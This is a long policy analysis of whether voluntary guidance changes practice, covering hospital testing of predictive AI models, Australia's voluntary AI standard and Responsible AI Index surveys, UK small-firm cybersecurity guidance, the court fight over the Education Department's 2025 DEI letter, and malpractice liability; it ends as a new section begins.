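Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 40% of those that did all three kinds of testing already used generative AI, and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one kind, 61% already used it. The hospitals that did all three may have been waiting until they knew how to test the new tools. But less testing did not always go with faster adoption, since only 28% of hospitals that did no testing used generative AI.

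### Did guidance cause the rise?

The Joint Commission's guidance came too late to have caused the rise between 2023 and 2024, but other advice was already available. NIST had published its voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023, and several organizations had proposed best practices for AI in healthcare. ONC mentions both in its analysis but does not credit them with the increase, and says researchers still need to learn how different frameworks contribute to testing.

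Binding federal rules arrived at the same time. An ONC rule that took effect in March 2024 covered predictive tools inside certified health records software and required developers to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including the data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer had validated it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. But the rule did not require hospitals to test anything. ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) shows that the requirements for predictive tools applied only from January 1, 2025, about three months after the 2024 survey closed, so they could have influenced the survey answers only if developers or hospitals prepared early.

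A second rule, which the federal government finalized in spring 2024, applied to hospitals directly. It prohibits discrimination in healthcare and covers the tools hospitals use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Hospitals preparing for this requirement would have had a reason to test for bias in particular, and bias testing did rise more than accuracy testing, by 13 points compared with 8. But bias testing also started from a much lower level, so it had more room to grow.

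Neither guidance nor the rules easily explain why independent hospitals did not change, since the nondiscrimination rule covers nearly all of them and anyone can download the NIST framework. A difference-in-differences calculation would show system members gaining 13 points more than independent hospitals on accuracy and 15 points more on bias, but this gap would not measure the effect of guidance, because both groups had access to the same advice. The most likely explanation is that several pressures encouraged testing and only hospitals with analysts could respond. The systems might have tested more even without these pressures, since they were running more models and some of those models had performed badly elsewhere.

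When ONC proposed dropping the information requirement, it said it had no public evidence that the rule had led hospitals to evaluate models on local data, according to Healthcare Dive. But the requirement had been in force for only about a year, and the published figures on testing came from before it applied, so there was hardly any evidence either way.

ONC finalized the change in October 2026. It removed 14 of its 60 certification requirements and revised seven others (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). It had proposed removing 34 (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). It still dropped the 31 pieces of information and the duty to manage risks, effective December 28, 2026. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment,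 and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule (summarized in Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee AI tools, not clinicians at the bedside. For testing, this seems the better argument. A hospital that knows which patients a model learned from can guess where it is likely to fail and test there first. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, but a small hospital has little power to insist on it. The nondiscrimination rule remains, and it is now the main federal protection for the many decision-support tools that the FDA does not review as medical devices.

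### What the Joint Commission certifies

In May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI released the promised playbooks, on subjects such as oversight committees, risk assessment and supervising vendors. In June the Joint Commission went beyond publishing advice and launched its voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. Organizations pay a fee based on their type and size.

The Joint Commission's certification covers an organization's processes, not its AI tools. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) lists five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, evaluating the safety and effectiveness of tools, and transparency and training. Reviewers may ask whether a hospital has written rules on permitted uses of AI or a plan for finding bias. As the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out, they do not certify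 that the hospital's sepsis model works, or even that the model is suitable for use with sepsis.

Certificates for individual models would soon be out of date, but certifying processes makes it easier for hospitals to comply on paper without changing what they do. This weakness may also have undermined third-party certification in Responsible Care. How far the certification avoids it depends on whether reviewers ask to see test results and what they do when the results are poor.

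In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, became the first organization to earn the certificate. Healthcare Dive reported that the process took three weeks and that the system had already used its own framework for governing AI for four years, so the framework predated the Joint Commission's guidance by about three years. Hackensack Meridian Health says that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools for safety, performance and bias, but its announcement gives no figures on how many it has tested or rejected. The certificate seems to have recognized existing good habits. That is normal for the first organization through a new program, and it means that more certified hospitals would not by itself show that certification was changing anyone's behavior.

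### How a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse

Certification may matter more for its later effects. When it announced the partnership in June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) said that its guidance would be for more than 80% of American healthcare organizations and programs. That figure is the intended audience, not the number that follow the advice, but few other bodies that issue voluntary AI guidance have regular contact with so many of the organizations they advise.

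The Joint Commission also affects hospitals' income, because Medicare accepts its accreditation, like that of other approved private bodies, as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for taking part. Accreditation is voluntary in law, since a hospital can choose another accreditor or a government inspection instead. But a hospital that has organized its procedures around one accreditor's standards would find it expensive and disruptive to leave over a disagreement about AI.

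ONC's certification of health records software works in a similar way. The October rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the program as voluntary, and no law requires developers to join. But hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing health data, so a developer that refused would lose much of its market.

AI certification has not reached that point. The Joint Commission could bring it there gradually by moving a few parts of the certification into its ordinary accreditation standards once enough large health systems meet them. The Coalition for Health AI's chief executive says that many of its member health systems are preparing to apply. As more of them earn the certificate, the rest may worry about explaining to a board, an insurer or a malpractice court why they don't have one.

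The first parts of the guidance to become compulsory will probably be those a visiting reviewer can check quickly, such as a written policy, a named committee and a list of tools. Most large hospital systems could soon have these ready. A requirement to test every important model on local patients would change practice much more, but it would be hardest for independent hospitals to meet, fewer than half of which tested most of their models in 2024. Many would need a vendor or a larger nearby hospital to do the testing, and the smallest would still have too few patients to learn much from it.

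## Has AI guidance changed what small firms do?

Small firms that use AI often take sensible precautions, but there is little evidence that guidance prompted them to do so. Many of these firms have probably never read any guidance. Australia offers the best test because its government published a voluntary national AI standard in September 2024 and sponsored surveys of organizations' AI practices before and after. However, those surveys leave out the smallest firms. The fullest evidence on how guidance reaches such firms comes from cybersecurity in the UK.

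### From ten guardrails to six practices

Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard was meant for every organization that builds or uses AI, whatever its size. Four of its ten "guardrails" were about running the organization: making someone accountable for AI, managing the risks, looking after data and keeping records. Two were about testing and monitoring AI systems and keeping them under human oversight. The other four concerned outsiders: telling people when they are dealing with AI, letting them challenge its decisions, sharing information along the supply chain, and consulting the people affected. A bank could hand most of these tasks to existing departments, but a plumber who uses a chatbot to write quotes would struggle to see what several of them meant.

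In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre replaced the standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices. SA Business Chamber's *Bridging the AI gap* lists them as identifying who is accountable, understanding AI's impacts, measuring and reducing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and keeping human control. A "Foundations" version is for organizations new to AI or using it only for low-risk work, and a longer version is for governance and technical specialists. The new list is shorter but may not be easier to follow. In *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, Fifth Quadrant, the research firm that runs the main survey, describes the guidance as more prescriptive than the standard, with more emphasis on checking systems once they are in use.

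### What organizations said and what they had done

The survey, the Responsible AI Index, began in 2021, but its method changed in 2024, so earlier results can't be compared with later ones. For its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 AI strategy decision-makers in March and April 2024, about five months before the standard came out. They all worked for organizations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI.

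On average, 78% of respondents agreed with eight statements about how responsibly their organization used AI, but only 29% had adopted the eight practices that Fifth Quadrant matched with those statements. Organizations had adopted about 12 of the 38 practices on the full list.

The size of the gap between 78% and 29% depends on how statements were matched to practices. For instance, 84% said their AI complied with privacy and security rules. This was matched to reporting security vulnerabilities, which 31% had done, but an organization that has found no vulnerabilities has nothing to report. Still, the matching is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The most common of the 38 practices, documenting how an AI system was developed, had reached only 49%, while the least popular statement had 69% agreement.

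Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) repeated the survey with 418 decision makers in April and May 2025, about seven months after the standard's release. This time 58% were highly confident about their human oversight of AI, but only 23% had adopted specific oversight measures, a gap of 35 points. Those measures are designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, so a firm with a simple chatbot may not need them. On a broader question, 37% had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, which narrows the gap to 21 points.

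Thirty-three percent of the organizations said they had the standard in place, but only 25% had given anyone a clearly designated role in the responsible use of AI, which is part of the first guardrail. So at least 8% of all the organizations claimed to have the standard but had not taken this basic step. That is about a quarter of those making the claim, and the true share is probably higher because some organizations with designated roles presumably never adopted the standard.

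### Did practice change after the standard?

The Index's headline score went from 44 out of 100 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. The score is a poor measure of practice because it includes plans. An organization gets two points for each practice it has adopted and one for each it plans to adopt, so one that planned to adopt every practice but had not yet adopted any would score 50 and fall in the second-highest group, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing."

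The list also grew from 38 practices to 45 between the two surveys, but the 2025 results include all of the original 38, so those can be compared directly. Adding up the percentages of organizations that used each practice gives the average number per organization, which was 12.0 in 2024, before the standard, and 12.1 in 2025, after it.

With samples of this size, the surveys could have missed a real change of about one practice per organization. A growing share of newer users may also have hidden some progress. Among organizations already using AI, the share with less than four years' experience rose from 69% to 79%, and newer users scored 12 points lower than experienced ones. That shift alone would have lowered the average score by about a point.

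The surveys also lack a comparison group, since the standard was available to every organization in the country. Practices might have declined without it, although it is hard to see why. Seven months is a short time for an organization to read a standard and reorganize its work. The surveys are therefore good evidence against a large, rapid effect, but they provide little evidence about a small or slow one.

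### The newest figures come from volunteers

Fifth Quadrant does not seem to have run another survey since. Its latest results come from an online version of the Index, which nearly 250 organizations chose to complete to receive a report on themselves. Their average score was 44, which matches the 2025 survey, and Fifth Quadrant takes this as a sign that the score fairly represents the whole country.

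Breaking down the scores makes the match look more like a coincidence. In the self-assessment, 31% of organizations were in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. The volunteers also rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 among the surveyed organizations on a similar question. Organizations that seek out an assessment probably already suspect that they are missing something.

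| Practice | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 25% | 28% | 53% |
| Reviewed global best practice | 24% | 27% | 46% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 35% | 41% | 32% |
| Set up recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 30% | 21% |
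| Adopted oversight measures for autonomous systems | 23% | 23% | 17% |

The volunteers were much more likely than the surveyed organizations to have held the meetings and formed the committees, but less likely to have the safeguards that matter once a system is running. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this pattern, though the two surveys give only weak evidence of it. Between 2024 and 2025, committees became more common and training for people who develop or deploy AI became less common (29% to 24%), but a few of the 38 practices would change that much by chance.

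### The firms the Index leaves out

None of the surveyed organizations had fewer than 20 employees, and a quarter of the 2025 sample had at least 1,000. Small businesses make up more than 98% of all Australian businesses (Barnes, 2026, *AI uptake surges among SMEs*), and Australian statistics usually define them as having fewer than 20 employees, so the Index excludes most of the country's firms. In the 2025 sample, organizations with 20 to 99 employees had adopted 13 of the 45 practices on average, compared with 16 at those with 1,000 or more. The gap is fairly narrow, but extrapolating from it to a firm with four employees would be risky.

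The National AI Centre commissions a separate monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized firms. The survey includes firms with no employees and weights the answers to reflect the national mix of businesses (National AI Centre, *How we collect data on AI adoption*). From December 2025 to February 2026, 43% of the firms were using AI to some extent (Saadeldin, 2026, *AI adoption insights*). About half of the users checked AI's output before it affected customers. Far fewer told customers they used AI or had a formal way for customers to raise concerns.

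Written policies seem rarer than this checking. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) cites a survey by the software company MYOB, Vido's employer, in which 85% of small and medium-sized firms had no formal AI policy. If 15% of firms have a policy and 43% use AI, at most about a third of the firms using AI have a policy. This comparison is crude because it combines two surveys, but it suggests that small firms are more likely to check without a policy than to have a policy and not check.

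Firms may check AI output without having been persuaded by guidance. An owner might read over a chatbot's draft before sending it to a customer, just as they would a new employee's. Most firms lack the precautions that depend more on being told, such as a complaints process. The monthly survey began in May 2024, four months before the standard, so it could help separate the effect of guidance from that of common sense if it has included questions about these precautions throughout. According to the ABS's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, the official 2026–27 business survey will include more questions on AI. That may provide a larger source of evidence, since the last round covered nearly 7,000 businesses.

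### Who hears about official guidance

For a decade, the UK has measured what small firms know about official cybersecurity guidance. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses, excluding sole traders, between August and December 2025.

| | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
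|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the "10 Steps" guidance | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
| Had a formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Had trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |

Smaller firms are behind at every level. Training is nearly as common as a policy in the largest firms, but less than half as common in the smallest. More tiny firms therefore seem to comply only on paper than would be expected from the Australian figures, although an owner with two employees may have told them what to watch out for without thinking of it as training.

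Even these awareness figures are probably too high, because interviewers read out the names and some people may say yes to any that sounds official. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 21% said they had heard of a code of practice for software suppliers that was only a few months old, but just 13% had heard of the Small Business Guide, which officials wrote for firms like theirs. When businesses were asked where they get advice without being shown a list, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, which produced much of the guidance.

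When prompted, 58% of businesses recalled at least one piece of official guidance or publicity, up from 38% a year earlier. Part of the rise is probably because DSIT added two new codes to the list. Of the businesses that recalled something, 38% said they had made a change as a result and 46% had done nothing. About 22% of all businesses (38% of 58%) therefore say that official guidance has changed something they do. That is a respectable share if true, but it relies on people's own accounts of why they acted.

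It is hard to tell from the survey whether the guidance made firms safer. Large firms had the most protection but were also the most likely to report breaches or attacks (69% did, compared with 42% of the smallest firms), presumably because they are bigger targets and better at noticing them.

The 2025 survey was the first to include questions about AI. The question about security measures to manage AI's risks went only to the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had such measures, or about 7% of all businesses. Firms that were only considering AI had little reason to have measures yet. At most about 35% of adopters had them, which would be the share if every firm with measures was among the 21% of businesses that had already adopted AI. The question covered only security, so it doesn't include checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes.

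### Why guidance misses small firms

The National Cyber Security Centre's *Motivating small organisations to take action* concludes that the government's guidance, including the agency's own, reaches too few small organizations, that they struggle to find what is relevant to them, and that the guidance does not enable them to act.

Guidance has trouble reaching small firms because they seldom go to the government for advice. Only 41% of the smallest firms in DSIT's survey had looked for any outside information on cybersecurity in the past year, and those that did mostly asked an IT provider or consultant. IT providers can act on guidance their customers have never seen, just as billing companies follow Medicare's guidance on behalf of doctors. In the UK, 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas covered by the government's Cyber Essentials certification, although only 17% had heard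 of the certification. The National AI Centre's *Building AI capability through collaboration* describes how the centre is trying a similar approach by working with a large bank, NAB, to train small businesses.

In May 2026 the Australian government launched AI.gov.au, a website that LabOnline's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026) describes as a "front door for AI." It should make guidance easier to find for owners who are looking for it, but it won't do much for those who aren't. In Saadeldin's figures, 54% of the firms not adopting AI said it wasn't relevant to their business. Most of them don't need AI guidance yet, unless their employees are using chatbots without telling them.

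Small firms that find guidance may still not act on it. The National Cyber Security Centre watched people use its website and found that they skimmed the text, got distracted by other pages and wrongly assumed they had already taken the recommended steps. This mistaken assumption is also a reason to distrust surveys in which firms report their own precautions.

### Does simpler guidance help?

The agency tested this with 67 firms of one to nine employees. Some received the existing Small Business Guide, some received a version rewritten as a series of actions, and some received an interactive toolkit. The toolkit presented similar actions in small steps, let users tick them off and rewarded progress. The firms had two weeks to complete as many of about 17 steps as they liked.

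Firms with the old guide completed 1.38 steps on average, those with the rewritten text completed 1.48, and those with the toolkit completed 4.00. Clearer writing alone made almost no difference, while the toolkit nearly tripled the number of steps completed. The test has weaknesses, most of which the National Cyber Security Centre acknowledges. It was small, the agency paid the participants, and they reported their own progress. The toolkit also rewarded people for ticking boxes, which gave them a reason to overstate their progress.

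A check on six other firms suggests that firms mostly report their steps accurately, since an adviser judged that they had correctly carried out 93% of the 133 steps they marked as done. But these firms were likely to be careful because they knew an expert might look at their work. In a five-month trial without payment, the toolkit had about 2,500 visitors, who completed an average of 7.9 of about 30 steps, excluding those who completed none. Many users were already interested in security, and about a fifth came through a network of centers that promote it.

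Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of AI guidance. If the UK result carries over, replacing ten guardrails with six practices will change little unless firms also get help working through the steps. The online self-assessment comes closer to providing that help, because it covers specific practices and gives each organization its own report, but an organization can complete it without adopting the practices. Either kind of tool also has to reach people. The UK agency aimed to get its toolkit to about 20,000 small organizations by April 2026, or roughly one in 275 in the country.

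## What happens when guidance is challenged in court?

A federal court can strike down guidance that binds people in practice, because an agency must normally set binding requirements through a legislative rule, with public notice and comment. The agency still has its money and its power to investigate after the ruling, so organizations may keep acting as if the guidance applied. The clearest recent example is a letter about diversity programs that the U.S. Department of Education sent to schools and colleges in February 2025. It was not about AI, but the same department sent schools its AI letter five months later.

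### When guidance counts as a rule

Courts can generally review guidance under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is a "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the action either settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. If the court finds that the guidance is a legislative rule, the agency loses unless it took comments first or had good cause not to.

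The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided most of the leading cases on how to distinguish binding rules from non-binding guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), it disregarded a disclaimer because the rest of the document was written as orders. In *General Electric v. EPA* (2002), it held that guidance is binding in practice if it reads as binding or if the agency applies it that way. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it gave most weight to the guidance's actual legal effect on regulated organizations. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh acknowledged in that case that the inquiry was "quite difficult and confused."

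The law recognizes two kinds of guidance. A policy statement explains how an agency plans to use its discretion, and everyone agrees that it must not be binding. An interpretive rule explains how the agency reads a law. According to Parrillo, more cases than not allow an agency to apply an interpretive rule rigidly, provided it actually reached the rule by interpreting the law. An agency in court therefore has good reason to argue that it was only explaining what the law already required.

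### How agencies draft around the test

Judges mostly look for mandatory wording, such as "shall" instead of "may." Parrillo found only one appeals court decision that clearly relied on how rigidly officials applied a document and not at all on its text, and one more that arguably did. Judges probably avoid examining how officials apply guidance because they would have to establish what officials did in many separate cases.

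Agencies have learned to avoid mandatory language in their guidance. A lawyer for medical device makers told Parrillo that the FDA had become careful about this. Lawyers at the EPA also check drafts for such language, and a former head of civil enforcement there said that they add a standard disclaimer, which would "usually satisfy a court." Yet drug companies follow FDA guidance about as closely as anyone follows guidance. A test that depends on wording therefore misses a good deal of guidance that organizations feel they can't refuse.

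Most guidance never reaches court. A company that needs a license from an agency has a strong reason not to sue it, so the most influential guidance may be the least likely to be challenged.

### The letter of February 14, 2025

The U.S. Department of Education based its letter, *Dear Colleague* (2025), on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against racial preferences in college admissions. The department argued that the decision's reasoning also covered hiring, scholarships, discipline, graduation ceremonies and the rest of school life. It criticized diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in general and told schools that dropping standardized tests to increase racial diversity would be illegal.

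The department stated in a footnote that the guidance "does not bind the public or create new legal standards." In the main text, it promised to begin checking compliance within 14 days, based on the letter's reading of the law, and warned that schools that broke civil rights law could lose federal funding. It introduced its list of steps for schools with the mild phrase "are advised to."

More than 60 higher education associations asked the department to withdraw the letter before the 14 days were up, according to the American Council on Education's *ACE, Higher Education Groups Urge Department of Education to Rescind DEI* (2025). Instead, the department cited the letter when it announced 51 investigations on March 14. Forty-five of them concerned universities that worked with the Ph.D. Project, which helps minority students earn business degrees.

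On April 3 the department gave states ten days, later extended to three weeks, to certify that they and their school districts complied with its reading of the law. The announcement, *ED Requires K-12 School Districts Certify Compliance with Title VI*, described the February letter as notifying schools that they "must cease" using racial preferences and stereotypes, a description that is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

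### How the letter fell

Three federal courts ruled on April 24, 2025. A judge in Maryland suspended the letter, and one in New Hampshire blocked the department from enforcing either the letter or the certification demand. A court in Washington, D.C., blocked the certification demand nationwide but not the letter.

On August 14, Judge Stephanie Gallagher of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland vacated both the letter and the certification, leaving them without legal effect (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The department had argued that it was only reminding schools of existing law. Gallagher asked why it had then needed a new website for reporting violations, twelve pages of answers to common questions, and a second certification less than a year after the last one. In the New Hampshire case, the department had also agreed to pause enforcement of the letter while keeping its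 right to enforce civil rights law in general. That distinction makes little sense if the letter only restated existing law.

Gallagher concluded that the letter was a legislative rule and that the department had skipped notice and comment. The department pointed to a footnote giving an email address for comments, but inviting comments on a finished document does not meet the requirement. A comment period alone would not have made the letter lawful, because she also found that it was arbitrary, too vague, contrary to free speech, and an attempt to control curriculum, which federal law forbids.

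The department appealed in October and dropped the appeal on January 21, 2026. In February it conceded the New Hampshire case as well. The final ruling there bars the department from enforcing, relying on or reviving the letter anywhere in the country, according to the ACLU of New Hampshire, which helped bring the suit. That nationwide reach is valuable because schooling is decentralized and very few districts could afford a case like this. The Maryland plaintiffs were teachers' unions, an association of sociologists and one school district in Oregon. In June 2026 the parties settled the remaining dispute over legal fees in their *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026). They asked the court to cancel its fee award but left the August ruling in place.

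### What institutions changed

At least 25 states signed the certification before the April rulings, within three weeks of receiving it. That is fast for state education departments, but signing may not have changed much, because a state that already believed its programs were legal could sign and carry on as before. Many districts in those states refused to sign or attached their objections. Kentucky told the U.S. Department of Education that it complied with federal law while encouraging its districts to continue their diversity work (Lustick, 2025). Mississippi said it could not force policies on independent districts, though it also cited a new state law against DEI.

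Some colleges went further than the letter required. Bose and Lawson (2026), in *A court ordered Trump's Department of Education to roll back its anti-DEI*, interviewed an administrator at an Ivy League medical school who had served on a committee reviewing compliance. The committee searched documents for words such as "diversity" and "health disparities" and worried about the names of journals in researchers' bibliographies. "We overdid it, I would say," the administrator said. The department had not specified what counted as a violation, which made it hard to tell how far compliance had to go.

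The U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for Higher Education* counts more than 300 colleges that changed their DEI policies, offices or requirements, including at least 175 that removed or restructured an office. These totals don't separate closures from reorganizations, or the letter's effect from that of other events, such as new state laws and the cancellation of billions of dollars in federal funding for Harvard, Columbia and other universities. All schools received the letter at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

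The most direct evidence of the letter's effect is that 31 institutions agreed to stop working with the Ph.D. Project, the focus of most of the investigations that cited the letter. Even so, being investigated probably influenced their decision more than the letter itself did.

*Trump Is Losing the Campus DEI Battle* (Minding the Campus, 2026), by an opponent of DEI programs, reaches a much less dramatic conclusion. It describes a check of the websites of 157 college libraries that had DEI policies in April 2025. By October, fewer than 20% had removed their policies or cut them back significantly, mostly under pressure from state governments. The count leaves out any library that deleted its policy in the first weeks after the letter, when fear was probably greatest, and library websites reveal little about admissions or scholarships. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that the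 letter transformed higher education.

The unlawful letter helped push some institutions to act within weeks, and the threat to their funding is the obvious reason. The evidence does not show how many would have kept their programs unchanged without the letter.

### Did they reverse course?

Institutions that had retreated mostly did not restore what they had cut, at least in the first weeks after the department gave up. Bose and Lawson found this when they looked at several universities in March 2026. A few institutions did restore or strengthen their policies. The library check found nearly as many policies strengthened as weakened between October and January. One school board announced that it would reinstate a policy in full once the department could no longer withhold funds over it, according to EdSurge's *Orders, Lawsuits, Rulings* (2025).

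Some universities made changes after the court had vacated the letter. Duke University still had a web page called "Advancing Racial Equity at Duke" in December 2025, four months after the ruling, and later redirected it to a page that does not mention race. Purdue University renamed its senate's diversity committee in February 2026. The letter no longer had any legal effect by then, so both universities were probably responding to pressure that the ruling had not removed.

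Higher Ed Dive reported that an Education Department spokesperson had told its sister publication, K-12 Dive, that civil rights law forbids racial preferences "with or without the February 14th Dear Colleague Letter" and that the department would keep enforcing it. Judge Gallagher noted that after she suspended the letter, the department kept opening investigations that did not mention it but appeared to rest on the same reading of the law. The Justice Department had also published guidance that the California Department of Education considered similar. Some of the original investigations had ended in agreements in which colleges promised to stop certain programs, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Trump Administration Drops Appeal to Defend Dear Colleague Letter on DEI* (2026).

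The formula for the expected cost of enforcement helps explain the caution. A court victory lowers *q*, the chance that a school will ultimately lose. It has much less effect on *p*, the chance of an investigation, or on *c*, what an investigation costs even a school that wins. This fits Parrillo's finding that when people follow guidance, the reason is rarely how judges might treat it.

Some changes were made only on paper. Archie Ervin, a former president of the national association of diversity officers, told Bose and Lawson that he advises some universities to rename their offices because they can do the same work under another title. This reverses the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, since these universities remove the structure but keep doing the work.

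### Soft wording and strong pressure

A court may strike down guidance that an agency words firmly, but organizations may ignore guidance worded softly enough to survive a challenge.

The reply is that guidance gets its force mainly from money and relationships, whatever its wording. The evidence mostly supports this. The FDA avoids mandatory language, but companies that need its approval follow its guidance anyway. Stronger wording would not give OSHA, the workplace safety agency, more inspectors. In the DEI case, pressure on colleges continued after the guidance was no longer in place.

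Wording still matters, though. Schools receive many letters from the government, and a 14-day deadline gave them a reason to read this one first. Firm wording seems to get a faster response and more attention, but only when the agency can act on its threat. The letter's vagueness probably increased its effect too, since a college that can't tell what is prohibited will avoid anything that might be. But vague guidance is a poor way to get organizations to do something specific. A hospital frightened by vague AI guidance might switch off a useful tool instead of testing it.

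### Could anyone challenge AI guidance?

The U.S. Department of Education's July 2025 letter on AI would be hard to challenge in court because it mainly told districts how they may spend grant money, and that permission imposes no obvious duty. An executive order had instructed the department to write the letter, as Education Week reported, but that order did not bind districts either.

The position could change if officials began rejecting grant applications because a project was not "educator-led," one of the letter's principles. A district could then argue, following *General Electric*, that the department was applying its advice as a rule. The district would have to find out why it had lost the grant and then persuade a judge to look beyond the letter's text, which judges seldom do. It might also hesitate to sue a department it hoped to get money from the next year.

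The test does not apply to much other AI guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, not state education departments or private accreditors such as the Joint Commission. A hospital that felt forced to follow the Joint Commission's AI guidance could not challenge it in court for skipping federal notice and comment. NIST is a federal agency, but it cannot punish a firm for ignoring its AI RMF, so a court would have little to set aside.

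### Guidance that disappears after an election

A change of government threatens AI guidance more than a lawsuit does. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, a week after the new administration took office. The laws did not change, so a small firm that screens applicants with software can still be liable for discrimination, but it has lost a plain explanation of how that might happen. The Education Department's withdrawal of its Biden-era document on biased AI in schools had a similar effect.

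Even attempts to make guidance more stable have not lasted. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to adopt formal procedures for issuing guidance, and 32 departments and agencies did so. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office and told agencies to rescind the procedures, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*.

Nobody seems to have measured whether such reversals teach organizations to wait. The high school in Streator, Illinois, held off writing an AI policy because its leaders feared having to start again, which fits that idea. But some state university libraries in Virginia acted without waiting for instructions. After a Democrat won the governorship in November 2025, they strengthened their public support for DEI, apparently because they expected the state's policy to change.

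The difference may come from how much money an organization loses when it changes course. A library can rewrite a web page in an afternoon and change it back after the next election, but a district that trains 400 teachers, or a hospital that hires an analyst to test its models for bias, can't get the money back if the guidance disappears. Frequent reversals should therefore discourage organizations most from following the expensive parts of guidance, while they go on adopting policies and statements they can easily drop. If so, political instability leads to more compliance on paper, even where it doesn't lead to less guidance.

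### Is guidance lawmaking without accountability?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors limited government, argues that agencies often use guidance to change the law with little or no input from the people it affects. It wants central review, searchable databases and public comment on important guidance. The legal scholar Robert Anthony went further in a 1992 article that remains the most cited work on the subject. He argued that agencies often set out to coerce people through guidance while pretending it was optional.

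Parrillo accepts that the pressure is real but thinks it rarely comes from bad faith. Congress created most of it by giving agencies the power to approve products and withhold money. Officials who refuse to make exceptions are often responding to companies and advocacy groups that want everyone treated alike. The DEI letter looks closer to Anthony's account than most guidance does, because the department chose to set a two-week deadline and to threaten funding in the same document as a disclaimer. But the department's leverage over schools came from a law Congress passed in 1964.

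Defenders of guidance reply that regulated organizations ask for it and would be worse off guessing. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo, "I cannot imagine a world without guidance." The FDA's experience suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Congress wrote procedures for FDA guidance into law in 1997, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute considers them largely successful, yet the agency still relies heavily on guidance.

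Those procedures give a drug company a chance to object before the FDA's advice is final, though they do not make it feel freer to ignore the agency. The case for using them with AI guidance is strongest when money depends on the guidance. A comment period on the DEI letter would at least have let schools ask which programs the department meant. A comment period on a template that a district is free to ignore would waste several months, and the tools might have changed by the time the template came out.

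## Does fear of liability spread guidance or discourage it?

Fear of liability can spread guidance or discourage it. It seems to speed up the spread once most of a profession already follows the guidance, particularly if the advice is simple and compliance is easy to prove. Before that point, it can discourage organizations from following the guidance, because departing from common practice or keeping records of their own failures gives future opponents something to use against them in court. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and predates AI.

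### How guidance enters a negligence case

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and harmed them by falling short of it. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional or organization in the defendant's position. Non-binding guidance can't set that standard on its own, but either side can offer it as evidence. A patient's lawyer can argue that a reasonable hospital would have followed the Joint Commission's advice on AI, and a hospital that did follow it can argue that it behaved reasonably. Most states have traditionally required an expert witness to explain to the jury how a medical guideline applies.

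Calling guidance "voluntary" gives an organization only limited protection, because the jury decides whether the organization acted reasonably, not whether it followed mandatory rules. Other organizations' practices also count as evidence, but in most fields they aren't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time.

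Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily did, which protected those who followed common practice. That may be changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, professors and lawyers, revised its statement of malpractice law. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes a shift from custom toward reasonable care, and KFF Health News' *Malpractice Standards Change From ‘Medical Custom’ To ‘Evidence-Based’* reports that the revision invites courts to consider evidence-based medicine. Well-supported guidance could then count against a hospital that didn't follow it, even if most other hospitals didn't either. The institute's statement is also non-binding, so each state's courts will decide whether to adopt it.

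### A hospital that missed a patient

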